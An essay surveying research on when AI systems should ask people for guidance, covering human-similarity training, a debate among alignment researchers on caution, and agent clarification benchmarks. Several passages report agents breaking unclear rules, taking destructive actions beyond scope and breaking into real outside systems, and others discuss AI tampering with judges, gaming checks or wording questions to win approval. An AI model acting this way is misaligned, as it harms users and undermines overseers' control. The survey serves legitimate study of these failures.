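The second approach measures agreement with people directly and trains models to increase it. Psychologists often use an odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one that doesn't belong. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most of the image models tested picked the cat, because they relied more on features such as texture and background color.

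Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tried to correct this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). They started with an existing collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people had made about pictures of 1,854 objects. Those choices cover less than half a percent of the about 1.06 billion possible sets of three objects.

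Training a large model directly on so few pictures would make it fit those pictures and forget much of what it knew. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore trained in three steps:

1. They took a strong image model, left its weights alone, and learned a simple adjustment to its output. If x is the model's list of numbers for a picture, the adjusted list is Wx + b. They chose W and b to match people's choices, including how uncertain people seemed to be. This gave them a "teacher".
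2. They used the teacher to make 10 million odd-one-out choices about pictures from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs.
3. They trained other models, the "students", to reproduce the teacher's choices, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

The similarity S of two pictures is the product of their adjusted lists, multiplied number by number and added up. The model's probability that pictures a and b belong together, leaving c as the odd one out, is

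e^(S_ab) / (e^(S_ab) + e^(S_ac) + e^(S_bc))

Suppose a model starts with similarities of 2 for the fox and starfish, 1 for the fox and cat, and 0 for the cat and starfish. It picks the cat as the odd one out with 67 percent probability. If training raises the similarity of the fox and cat to 3, it picks the starfish with 71 percent probability.

The adjustment raised the teacher's agreement with people's choices from 44.2 to 61.7 percent. Guessing would score 33.3 percent, and people disagree enough that about 66.7 percent is the most any model could expect. Muttenthaler and colleagues also collected new choices from 473 people and tested the students on them. These are the results for a standard image classifier:

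| The three pictures | Before | After | One person's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| From three different categories | 36.1% | 67.7% | 61.9% |
| All from one category | 46.0% | 60.0% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 88.7% | 94.0% | 89.2% |

The classifier had already learned to tell categories apart, but it did not capture how they relate. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits that shared their color or texture. After further training, it placed lizards near other animals.

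For a system that has to know when to ask, the most useful result is that training made the models' uncertainty more closely match people's response times, which are longer for difficult choices. On pictures from three different categories, the correlations rose from almost nothing (−0.01 to 0.18) to about 0.5. Agile Deliberation had avoided asking about the images its model was unsure of, because those weren't the ones people found ambiguous. Training on human judgments seems to reduce that mismatch.

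The students also learned new categories from fewer examples. With a single labeled picture per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and test, and one model became 2.7 times as accurate at identifying pet breeds. But the students kept most of this gain when Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the training with a teacher that had not been adjusted using the human choices. Adding those choices improved accuracy in 80 of 110 combinations, usually slightly. Their effect on the odd-one-out task was much larger. On the original 1,854 objects, the standard classifier scored 47.5 percent with the unadjusted teacher and 60.5 percent with the adjusted one.

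### Fifty things you might do

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether judging similarity as humans do also helps a system learn what people approve of. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a storekeeper, refusing to pay a taxi driver, and buying a coffee at a local cafe. One group of people rated how moral each action was from 0 to 100, and another rated how similar each pair of actions was.

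A simple learning program then chose among ten actions at a time and received a reward close to the morality rating of its choice. It practiced on 25 of the actions for up to 1,000 steps, then chose among the other 25, which it had never tried, without further feedback. Instead of the descriptions, the program had a table showing how similar each pair of actions was, so it could guess that an action was bad if it resembled others that had earned low rewards.

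Wynn and colleagues took these tables from about 20 language models. The more closely a model's table matched people's similarity ratings, the better the program did on the new actions, with a correlation of 0.63 for morality. The correlation rose to 0.77 when they counted only the similarities between practiced and new actions, and fell to 0.50 when they counted only those among the practiced actions. This makes sense, because to judge a new action, the program has to use the practiced actions that are relevant to it.

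They also compared people's own similarity ratings with a table based only on the length of each description. The program made 1,000 choices among new actions, and a choice counted as bad if people had rated it below 50:

| What the program had to learn | Bad choices, human similarity | Bad choices, text length |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 3 | 430 |
| Morality | 18 | 438 |
| Honesty | 75 | 547 |
| Enjoyability | 398 | 578 |
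| Compassion | 410 | 562 |

Human similarity always did better, but about four times in ten the program still chose an action that people considered uncompassionate. Language models with more human-like tables didn't help the program predict how difficult people would find new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect that this is because difficulty depends so much on the person.

### What the similarity ratings already contain

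One objection to this result is that the similarity ratings may already give the program knowledge of human values. People probably rate stealing a quarter as similar to cheating a taxi driver because both involve taking money that belongs to someone else. If so, the ratings reflect their moral views. In the simulations that Wynn and colleagues ran before the human experiment, they computed the similarities from the morality scores, so those similarities did contain moral information.

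The objection seems right about where the knowledge comes from. But the ratings supply knowledge of what matters and leave out most of the verdict. The program can infer from the table that if one theft is bad, another probably is too, but not whether theft is good or bad. Wynn and colleagues used the same similarity ratings for all ten qualities they studied, from honesty to popularity, and changed only the rewards. The program is in a position close to that of the friend who phoned about the skimmed milk.

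Supporters can add that this knowledge takes little human input to collect, though the results for the 50 actions don't show this. The similarity survey collected about 28,000 ratings, while scoring every action directly took only 1,000 ratings for morality alone and 10,000 for all ten qualities. For a short list of actions, designers would do better to ask people what they think of each one.

Reusing the same human judgments for different tasks saves effort. Muttenthaler and colleagues used 4.7 million choices about 1,854 pictures to build a teacher model that could compare more than a million pictures, then used it to improve models built for quite different tasks. At three seconds each, the choices would take about 3,900 hours, or two years of one person's working time. Nobody had to anticipate which differences would matter for any particular task, and none of the participants had to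 explain their values.

But similarity depends on the purpose, as Goodman's example of the passengers and pilot showed. Someone with a milk allergy would sort burritos differently from someone who keeps kosher. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't account for context and that people in different cultures may judge similarity differently. Wynn and colleagues surveyed only English-speaking internet users in the United States.

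People's judgments also depend on how the question is presented. If they see photographs of three burritos, one containing ricin and one on a blue plate, they will probably pick the one on the blue plate as the odd one out. If they read a description that mentions the ricin, they will pick the burrito containing it. Somebody, or the system's own model of the world, must therefore put the ricin into the description before people's judgments can reflect that it matters.

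### Where the judgments run out

A system most needs to ask about rare cases, but there is little evidence that training on human judgments helps with them. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested their student models on finer distinctions within five categories. Training on human judgments clearly improved agreement with people about animals and automobiles, but there was no apparent difference between training methods for fruits, furniture and vegetables. They suggest this is because the original 1,854 objects included fewer from those three categories. If so, the method helps least with the kinds of objects for which there are the fewest human judgments.

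The students did cope better with some kinds of novelty. They improved at recognizing breeds of dog that were missing from the training examples, and their accuracy on natural photographs chosen to fool image models rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points. The average gain on corrupted photographs and artistic renditions was under two points, and some models got slightly worse. These tests used unfamiliar examples of familiar categories. The new actions in Wynn and colleagues' experiment were also ordinary and came from the same source as the old ones.

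An unprecedented case is harder, because people may not have settled views for a model to copy. Suppose you asked a thousand people to pick the odd one out from a sleeping woman, a cryonically suspended brain and a rock. Some would pick the rock, others would pick the woman, and many would hesitate. A system that could predict this hesitation would have a good reason to ask for guidance, even if it didn't know why people hesitated. Muttenthaler and colleagues' student models learned to predict it for ImageNet photographs, where the difficult choices are between everyday objects such as lemons and telephone booths.

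## Armstrong, Shah and Byrnes on how much value knowledge caution needs

A system that can predict when people would hesitate has learned something about human values, but it is hard to say how much. In late 2021, Armstrong argued that caution requires so much of this knowledge that a cautious AI might as well have all of it. Two other alignment researchers, Rohin Shah and Steven Byrnes, disputed this in the comments on his post. All three accepted that the AI needs some knowledge of human values, but they disagreed about how much it needs and who has to supply it.

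### Two strawberries on a plate

Armstrong starts from a task Yudkowsky proposed. An AI must make two strawberries identical down to their cells, but not their molecules, and put them on a plate without killing everyone on Earth. Some researchers hope to build an AI that can do this safely and then teach it human values, perhaps by having it work out what moral philosophers would conclude after a thousand years of thought. Armstrong thinks the AI has to learn those values before it can do the task safely.

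Armstrong's reason is that such a powerful AI can't avoid affecting the world. It may order supplies, and people will react just because they know it exists. Small disturbances also grow, so almost anything it does will eventually change the weather. Its designers therefore have to ask for no large or dangerous impact, rather than no impact, and Armstrong argues that human values define what counts as "large" and "dangerous".

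Suppose an AI notices that its work has very slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by the mass it moves, this effect is vastly larger than killing every human, because all living people together weigh around 500 million metric tons, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. An AI that measured impact in kilograms might kill everyone to correct the orbits without interference. People care a lot about keeping their savings, but hardly care about those orbits or about which strangers happen to meet and have children.

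The AI will also encounter situations that its training didn't cover, and it has to estimate how bad they are even just to avoid them. Armstrong concludes that it needs concept extrapolation. In his AXRP interview he compares this to what physicists did when they gave up the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light. They had to extend their earlier results, which weren't all wrong, into a new framework. He thinks this skill, plus some basic information about human values, would be almost enough for alignment.

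A commenter suggested that people ignore chaotic changes in the weather only because they can't control them. An AI that wanted to knock an apple off a table with a fan might foresee that the breeze would eventually steer a hurricane, and it would then have to consider an effect that no person using a fan has had to think about. The reply was that people would still be mostly indifferent to the same weather arriving six days late. That seems right, but recognizing it requires some knowledge of people.

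### A definition that needs values and a behavior that may not

Armstrong's argument supports the objection's fifth premise, that only knowledge of what humans value can pick out the features that matter. But he draws a conclusion about what an AI must know to avoid a dangerous impact from how we define one. Alex Turner, who was then working on ways to limit an AI's impact, had warned against that kind of inference in 2020.

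Turner was responding to Matthew Barnett, who had argued that an AI can't reliably pursue even a given goal in new surroundings without some information about human values. Barnett's example is a spacecraft trained to land on landing pads that all have red paint and a ring of flags. The craft then sees a distant crater that somebody has painted red. The training data can't show whether the paint or the flags make something a landing pad, and Barnett argues that people favor the flags because of their own preferences. He also wanted to distinguish acceptable failures, such as a crash, from unacceptable ones, such as an AI intelligently working against its users, and saw no way to do this without inferring human values.

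Turner replied that people should be more careful about saying that something "requires value-laden information". A behavior may seem to require it under one definition even though designers could produce the behavior another way. For example, an AI that only does small things shouldn't need a full specification of human values, although the obvious description is an AI that avoids everything people would dislike. Turner also suggested checking whether the same reasoning would make wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own reward signal, look like a problem about values, in which case the reasoning may prove too much.

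Turner's candidate for such a method was attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an action for changing how well the AI could pursue a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Killing everyone would remove anybody who might interfere with the AI, so it would greatly change the AI's prospects for almost any goal, while slightly shifting the planets' orbits a billion years from now would hardly change them. So the penalty would probably rank Armstrong's two impacts as people do, even though nobody had told the AI that people matter.

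If this works, the fifth premise is false for catastrophes that give an AI more power. It doesn't help much with actions that barely change what the AI can do next, such as serving a burrito with ricin in it or raising a patient's serotonin by 5 percent. Turner's own claim was also limited. He guessed, with low confidence, that designers can have only two of these three things: large effects, such as a cure for cancer; no need to specify the concepts the AI uses to describe the world; and few or no assumptions about human values.

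Others doubted that the method would make powerful systems safe. *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* is skeptical of Turner's hope for a safeguard that works "without assuming anything about the objective." Turner himself was less hopeful in a 2021 interview with AXRP. Even if researchers found the right limit on impact, he expected competition to push companies to relax it gradually, and one company going too far could be enough for a disaster.

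### What GPT-3 already knew

Shah agreed with Armstrong that "dangerous" and "large" depend on human values and that any realistic safe AI will contain some information about those values, but he called this a very weak conclusion. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before, was far from superintelligent, yet Shah thought it might already have more knowledge of human values than he did. In his view, designers would have to try very hard to keep such knowledge out.

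Shah thinks it doesn't follow that designers must build in all of human values, since the AI could instead do what a well-motivated person does when working for somebody else. Armstrong gave a difficult case in which an AI knows that its actions will determine which of two new AI designs people deploy, and either design will put the world in an unfamiliar situation. Shah answered that a good personal assistant would describe both possibilities, explain their consequences and ask which one the person prefers. If the AI can predict that the answer will depend on the order of its questions, it should ask the person how they would like to be asked. If there is no time to ask, it should make its best guess.

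So Shah concedes the fifth premise, and therefore the weaker reading of the objection's conclusion, that the system already knows which differences matter. He thinks there is still a point in asking. The designers get much of that knowledge with no extra work when they train a model on human writing, and the person still decides between the two AI designs.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett later drew a related lesson from GPT-4, arguing that people at MIRI should probably now consider alignment easier than they used to. This is weaker evidence against Soares's story about wind and brains than it might seem, because Soares had already recognized that a system might know what humans value and not use that knowledge.

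Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, gave Shah a case where asking might not be enough. A friend sends you a new moral argument, but your AI suspects that a hostile AI has compromised the friend and written the argument to manipulate you. Shah said your AI should warn you and let you choose whether to read it. Dai replied that unless the AI can tell good philosophy from philosophy designed to persuade, careless people will read such messages and be corrupted, while careful people will stop discussing philosophy with anyone. Shah thought this problem deserved attention but fell outside his claim, which covered only failures caused by an AI not knowing what a person wants. One of his examples was an AI that injects you with heroin because it predicts you will then want more.

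That reply is fair, but Dai's case still matters for a task AI. The AI learns a person's verdict from their answer only if their judgment is still their own when they answer.

### A cup of tea and a runaway trolley

Byrnes described an AI that makes tea but refuses to solve the trolley problem, in which someone must either let a runaway trolley kill several people or divert it so that it kills one. Neither option is obviously acceptable, so the AI does nothing and hands the decision to its supervisor. It doesn't need to know which choice is right. Armstrong replied that even making tea would require the AI to know so much about acceptable tradeoffs that "it may as well be fully aligned anyway".

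Byrnes suspected that Armstrong was picturing a very long list of human preferences, such as Alice's liking for having all her teeth, watching football and the view from her window. Each item takes the designers one unit of effort to add. If a cautious AI needs 10,000 items and a fully aligned one needs 11,000, designers who have made an AI cautious have already done most of the work of aligning it, and might as well add the last 1,000.

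But Byrnes doesn't think the designers' work grows with the number of norms. An AI that watched a lot of YouTube videos could form a decent concept of behavior that most people would regard as "uncontroversial and compatible with prevailing norms". The designers would then have to make the AI keep its actions within that concept. This second step takes the same effort for a hundred norms as for a hundred thousand, because the AI can learn more complicated norms by watching more videos. The designers would have to do much more work to get the AI to learn everything about Alice, including her odd tastes and what she would want in bizarre situations.

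This is the most useful idea in the exchange because it separates how complicated the knowledge is from how much of it the designers have to supply. People who raise the objection tend to treat these as the same. But Byrnes doesn't say how to do the second step, and the burden on the designers could stay constant and still be very high.

Byrnes sketches what the AI might check. A plan is acceptable only if it matches each of three ideas by less than 1 percent: "I'm causing destruction", "the supervisor wouldn't like this" and "I'm changing my own motivation". If no plan passes, the AI does nothing, so nobody should put it in charge of a car or an electric grid. To keep it from being constantly paralyzed, Byrnes would let it ask for help. If a plan would solve global warming but also push the world into uncharted territory, the AI can ask its supervisor whether to go ahead anyway. It might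 word the question to get a yes, so Byrnes suggests that it send raw data about its plan for the supervisor to inspect.

Byrnes also concedes the fifth premise, but he partly denies the third, that a safe system must prioritize features that could change a person's verdict. His AI can stay safe by doing nothing, so it needs priorities only to be useful. Even then, it asks only when a promising plan fails one of its checks, so it has no reason to ask at length about details like wind.

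### The video that hypnotizes its viewer

Checks like these become less reliable when the AI searches hard for plans that pass them. One commenter warned that an optimizer with handwritten criteria for acceptable plans will find plans that meet them all but violate others that nobody wrote down.

Suppose the checks wrongly approve one harmful plan in every million plans the AI considers. If it considers a hundred plans, the chance that a harmful one passes is only about 0.01 percent. If it considers a billion, about a thousand will pass. The AI may also prefer those to the safe ones, since a plan that ignores something people care about can often get more done. The commenter concluded that the AI can't use such checks to come up with its plans. Something else has to steer it toward sensible ones, and that guidance may also have to come from people.

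Armstrong gave an example in his follow-up post, *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* An AI tries to convince somebody to do something reasonable by making an explanatory video. Making a video and being convinced by one are both ordinary, but the AI has chosen a color scheme that happens to hypnotize this particular viewer.

Byrnes replied that having people grade the AI's behavior would indeed teach it to look acceptable, but he wanted the AI itself to apply the concept to the whole plan as it understands it. An AI that knows the colors will hypnotize the viewer can tell that this isn't normal persuasion.

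That answers the example, because the AI chose the colors for their effect, but it doesn't fully answer the commenter. The AI's concept of normal behavior may also contain mistakes that a search could find. It learned that concept from videos of people doing ordinary things, which leave many features unsettled, just as the five good burritos did.

### Six centimeters to the right

In the same follow-up, Armstrong came closest to restating the objection when he discussed Shah's proposal. He writes that even knowing when to ask is "non-trivial". "Shall I move six cm to the right?" is usually a pointless question, but it becomes vital if a cat is trapped between the AI and the wall. Armstrong says the AI should ask when an issue is important to humans, and in a way that brings out what they really want. He argues that both are much easier if the AI already knows their preferences, and doubts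 that it can do them without that knowledge.

The cat example supports only the weaker reading of the objection. To ask about the cat, the AI has to know that people mind when something crushes a cat, which it can learn from any large collection of human writing. It doesn't have to know what its user thinks about population ethics. As in Soares's example of the brains, an AI that knows enough to ask hardly needs the answer.

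A commenter argued that a person, Alice, could meet Armstrong's requirements when helping Bob without knowing everything he would want on reflection. The commenter thought she could probably even help an alien, making mistakes but not catastrophic ones, unless the alien had very strange values, such as believing that nothing is worse than someone saying a certain word. Armstrong disagreed, arguing that if the alien were different enough, Alice would interpret everything it did and said using human assumptions, as people do when they watch a game of poker.

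The commenter answered that Alice should first learn how the alien thinks and be very conservative until she has. But to be conservative, she needs some idea of what could upset the alien, since even standing still might. Armstrong is right that she can't start from nothing, but an AI trained on human writing already knows much more about people than Alice knows about the alien.

In the follow-up, Armstrong also gives up the strongest form of the original claim. He writes that everyone in the discussion agrees an AI can be aligned without knowing all of human values, provided it knows enough "structural assumptions" to deduce more when it needs to. He still doubts that human feedback alone can provide those assumptions, and suggests combining feedback with other ways of learning values. Each could improve the other, since an AI with better motives would ask better questions and learn more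 from the answers.

### Leaving caution to the learner

Five years earlier, in a comment on the burrito problem, Christiano (2016) had proposed that designers might not need to build caution in at all. He felt "hopeless" about the case where designers hope that the AI will extend "burrito" from the examples to new cases as they intended. But if they have a judge, a process they can actually run to determine whether a thing is a burrito, the AI only has to avoid mistakes about what the judge would accept.

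In that second situation, Christiano argued, caution should develop during training. Suppose the AI earns 1 point for each burrito the judge accepts, loses 100 for each one it rejects, and gets nothing if it serves nothing. If p is the probability that the judge would reject a burrito, the expected score for serving it is

(1 − p) − 100p = 1 − 101p

This is positive only when p is below about 1 percent. The AI therefore earns the most by serving things that are definitely burritos. If that concept is easy to learn, the AI will learn it, and nobody has to design a method for finding conservative concepts.

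Yudkowsky objected that this makes the problem harder. He thought generalizing cautiously from a few sample burritos was much simpler than defining an ideal judge, which would have to recognize every poison that people could detect given enough computing power. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming that the AI couldn't tamper with the judge or fool it by using a poison the builders didn't know about.

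Christiano replied that the difficulty depends on how powerful the judge has to be. He agreed that an extremely powerful judge would be hard to build, but thought one only modestly more powerful than the AI making the burritos might be practical. The designers could check one burrito in a hundred and use 50 times as much computing power on each check as the AI uses to make a burrito, which would increase the total computing power by only half. Christiano thought a modest advantage would probably be enough, but he wasn't sure. He didn't expect that designers could simply ask the judge to evaluate a burrito, and he said the biggest open problem in his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

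Christiano argues persuasively that the learner can set its own priorities by predicting what the judge will reject, so its designers don't have to solve the problem raised by the third premise. But the judge now has to know what matters. If the judge can't detect ricin, the AI isn't penalized for serving it and has no reason to ask about it. This leaves Yudkowsky's question about unknown poisons unanswered.

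In his comment on the tank photographs, beneath Arbital's article, Christiano goes further in conceding the fifth premise, because his only worry there is whether the system is motivated to ask. His first reaction was to build systems that respect people's preferences about how the systems compute, including when they should ask. On this view, "check with me before you do something like that" is another preference that a system can learn in the same way as the rest.

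A system can know that its user would want it to ask a question and still not ask. If training rewards finished burritos but never good questions, the system only loses time by asking. Researchers can now measure how often language models fail to ask in such cases.

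## Language-model agents deciding when to stop and ask

A language model learns a great deal about brains, wind and ricin in training, before anyone assigns it a task. Shah made much the same point about GPT-3, while Christiano was concerned with whether a system would be motivated to ask. Researchers have since tested when *agents* (language models that can use tools such as a command line or a web browser) stop and ask.

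Suppose the friend from the supermarket comes home with skimmed milk that the household can't use. This could have happened in three ways:

- The friend didn't know that anybody cares about fat content.
- The friend knew, but didn't notice that this carton was skimmed.
- The friend noticed, suspected that the household might mind, and bought it anyway to get home sooner.

Soares's story about wind and brains illustrates the first kind of failure, not knowing that a difference matters. A friend who overlooked the label or ignored it doesn't need to learn anything more about what people value. The household can find out which kind of failure it was by asking the friend whether fat content matters. Researchers can run a similar test on a model by showing it the crucial detail on its own, or by changing its instructions without telling it anything new about the case.

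### One missing fact

The simplest tests leave one fact out of a problem. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have now? The answer is x₀ − x₁, where x₀ is the number she started with and x₁ is the number she ate, but the problem gives only x₁. The model has to choose the question about x₀ from a list.

The tested models were from 2024 and early 2025 and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They scored above 80 percent on school math but only 40 to 50 percent on logic and planning puzzles. The logic puzzles give rules about an imaginary person, for example that Alice is stubborn if she is jittery and strange. Each has an average of about 38 possible questions. Models often picked the wrong question even when they could solve the puzzle with all the facts.

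Knowledge of people doesn't help with these puzzles. A fact matters if it settles the answer, and a model can work that out from the rules. Current models would probably score much higher, but the results show that a model that can solve a problem can't always see what is missing from it.

### Bug reports with the details removed

Requests for software are more like an order for a burrito, because people leave out what they take for granted. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write vague summaries of 500 real reports of software problems. They then gave six models either the full report or the summary, and the models could question a simulated user who had the full report.

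The researchers counted a question as missed if a model got the summary and didn't ask anything in its first three turns. They counted it as needless if the model got the full report and asked anyway. One version of the instructions just said that the model could ask if anything was unclear, while another said that asking was critical to success:

| Model | Missed, neutral instructions | Needless, neutral instructions | Missed, strong encouragement | Needless, strong encouragement |
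|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With strong encouragement, Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything, which takes no judgment, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Claude Sonnet 4's result is more informative because encouragement led it to ask fewer unnecessary questions and miss fewer necessary ones. The instructions didn't tell it which details matter in a bug report, so it must already have been able to tell many of the summaries from the full reports. More than half of the questions it missed under neutral instructions therefore probably weren't due to ignorance.

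When required to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89 percent as many problems from the summaries as from the full reports. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Deepseek-v2 often asked about technical details that a user wouldn't know.

A vague summary is easy to spot, at least for a person. The gaps in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) are harder to find because they are hidden inside the work. Human annotators put three to five gaps into each of 300 tasks, half of them software problems and half database queries. A task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of racing data without defining "quick". A simulated colleague answered any question about a planted gap and called every other question irrelevant.

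| Model | Gaps missed, database | Needless questions, database | Gaps missed, software | Needless questions, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 46% | 65% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 64% | 64% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 46% | 73% | 48% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 45% | 77% | 44% |

A question counted as "needless" if it didn't concern a planted gap, even if it was sensible. A model had to fill every gap to pass, so missing one meant failing. Even a model that finds 61 percent of the gaps will find all four in a typical task only about 14 percent of the time, if its chances are independent. The models solved 86 to 91 percent of the database tasks within three attempts when they had complete information, but the best solved 39 percent when they had to decide what to ask.

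Noticing what a request leaves out depends largely on examining the data. Claude Opus 4.6 found only 11 percent of the database gaps when it had the task description but couldn't examine the database. The word "quick", for example, seems clear until you see that the data contains times in seconds and no cutoff. But examining the data isn't enough. Trinh and colleagues read through failed attempts and found that some models confidently held a wrong belief and never detected the gap, while others detected a lot of uncertainty and still got the task wrong.

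Designers can train a model to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a fairly small model for finding gaps and for not asking irrelevant questions. It improved at both asking and the tasks themselves, and the improvement carried over from one type of task to the other. The annotators who wrote the gaps supplied the knowledge of what matters. *Asking What Matters* (2026) derives this knowledge by measuring how much each type of missing information affects success on software tasks, and bases its training on the results. People then don't have to judge each question, but this method can only teach a model to prioritize what the tests check.

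### Nothing breaks when a rule is missing

A missing goal interferes with the work, so an agent has a reason to notice it. A missing rule doesn't. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested this with 48 tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder or producing a report from a log. They wrote versions of each task that left out or blurred the goal, the background information or the rules. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempted every version in four different *harnesses*, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. These are some of the results:

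| What the agent was told | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Everything except the goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Rules with unclear limits | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| No rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The last row is partly unfair, since nobody can be expected to follow a rule they haven't been told. The runs with unclear rules are a better test. In one task, the instructions forbid the agent to use clearly secret material but list tools for reading user profiles among its resources. A careful person would ask whether the profiles count as secret. Agents broke the rules in more than half of the runs with unclear rules, and they finished the task almost as often as when they had all the information.

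Huang and colleagues also estimated how much more often agents would have succeeded if someone had answered the questions they asked. Success would have risen by 24 percentage points where the goal was missing, but by only about three where the rules were missing or unclear. Agents mostly asked when they couldn't continue the task.

How often agents asked for clarification also depended on the harness. With the same five models, agents asked in 26.6 percent of runs in one harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three. A harness doesn't change what a model learned in training, so the difference can't come from the models not knowing what matters.

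Telling agents that the stakes are high also doesn't make them much more careful. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 routine jobs, like deleting old files or restarting a service, and wrote 32 versions of each request. Some versions made it unclear what to do or which object to do it to, and some indicated that a mistake would spread through a shared system and be impossible to undo. These warnings barely made agents less likely to act, and in 56 to 68 percent of the runs where agents acted, they affected something they shouldn't have touched or went further than necessary.

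Programmers have written so much about people deleting the wrong database that it is hard to believe the models hadn't learned of the danger. However, the researchers had turned off the usual step in which a person confirms each action, and an agent might reasonably take that as a sign to go ahead. Even when confirmation is required, some users probably approve actions without reading the requests. Ji and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, that users of its coding agent approve 93 percent of permission requests.

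Sometimes the user doesn't know what to specify. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose payments keep timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a feature that retries them, but the shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments actually went through, so retrying them would charge those customers twice. The owner would see at once that this is unacceptable, but hasn't looked at the records and has no reason to mention it.

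Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks like this, in which the agent could discover every unstated requirement from the project itself. Eight leading models scored 53 to 67 percentage points lower than when the instructions listed all the requirements. Usually the agents had failed to use the evidence. Some never opened the relevant record, and others had the answer on screen and ignored it. A model that can write payment software surely knows that customers mind being charged twice, so these failures don't seem to come from ignorance of what people value.

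### How often a coding agent stops in practice

These tests create gaps on purpose, whereas Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines ordinary use of its coding agent, Claude Code. In 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a summary by the software company Cosmic, Claude Code asked questions in 16.4 percent of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1 percent.

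Claude Code asked more often as tasks got harder, which is encouraging because an agent that asked at random would not. But this doesn't show how often it failed to ask when it should have. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks.

When Claude Code stopped, it was offering a choice between approaches 35 percent of the time, clarifying a vague request 13 percent of the time, and seeking approval before acting 11 percent of the time. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct something, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Some of those interruptions must have answered questions that Claude Code should have asked.

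Users also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without individual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for problems, so more depends on whether the agent recognizes when it should ask.

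### Twelve models as rival hypotheses

Another way to find ambiguous cases is to give the same request to several models and see where they disagree. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* to find gaps in the written guidelines that companies train their models to follow. They generated more than 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other. In one, an internet company asks whether to charge poor rural customers less than wealthy city customers, a conflict between social equity and business effectiveness.

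Zhang and colleagues scored the answers of twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on a scale from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favoring it). They used the standard deviation of the scores to measure disagreement. The standard deviation is 3 if six models score 6 and six score 0, but only about 1.4 if eleven score 5 and one scores 0. At least two models differed meaningfully on over 220,000 requests, and on more than 70,000 some models favored a value that others opposed.

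The researchers checked five OpenAI models against the guidelines that OpenAI publishes. All five broke at least one principle 5 to 13 times as often in cases where models disagreed strongly. The principles often conflicted. For example, one principle was to assume that a user means well, and another was to withhold risky information. The three models that graded the answers agreed only moderately about which ones complied.

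This is close to the method of asking whenever hypotheses disagree. Each model is in effect a hypothesis about how to behave, and nobody had to write the hypotheses down or make them differ. The people who wrote the guidelines can then answer the question for thousands of cases at once. The method works because the models had already learned from human writing what pricing, fairness and risk are about. Disagreements about something irrelevant, such as wind, would have been useless.

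People's values also entered through the requests. Zhang and colleagues built the requests from a list of 3,307 values that earlier research had found in Claude's conversations, so every request already contained a difference that somebody might care about. They acknowledge that the list favors values that Claude tends to express, and that models may disagree for reasons unrelated to the guidelines. The method also can't flag a case that all twelve models get wrong in the same way, which could well happen with models trained on much of the same text.

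### Evidence that looked real on its own

Asking is useful only if a system acts on what it recognizes. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to it. They could have stopped, but they had nobody to ask because no person was in the conversation.

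In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the same model each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged that 79 percent of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the systems were real in about 1 percent of its steps. The model could recognize evidence that the systems were real, but it stopped doing so reliably once it had settled on a plan.

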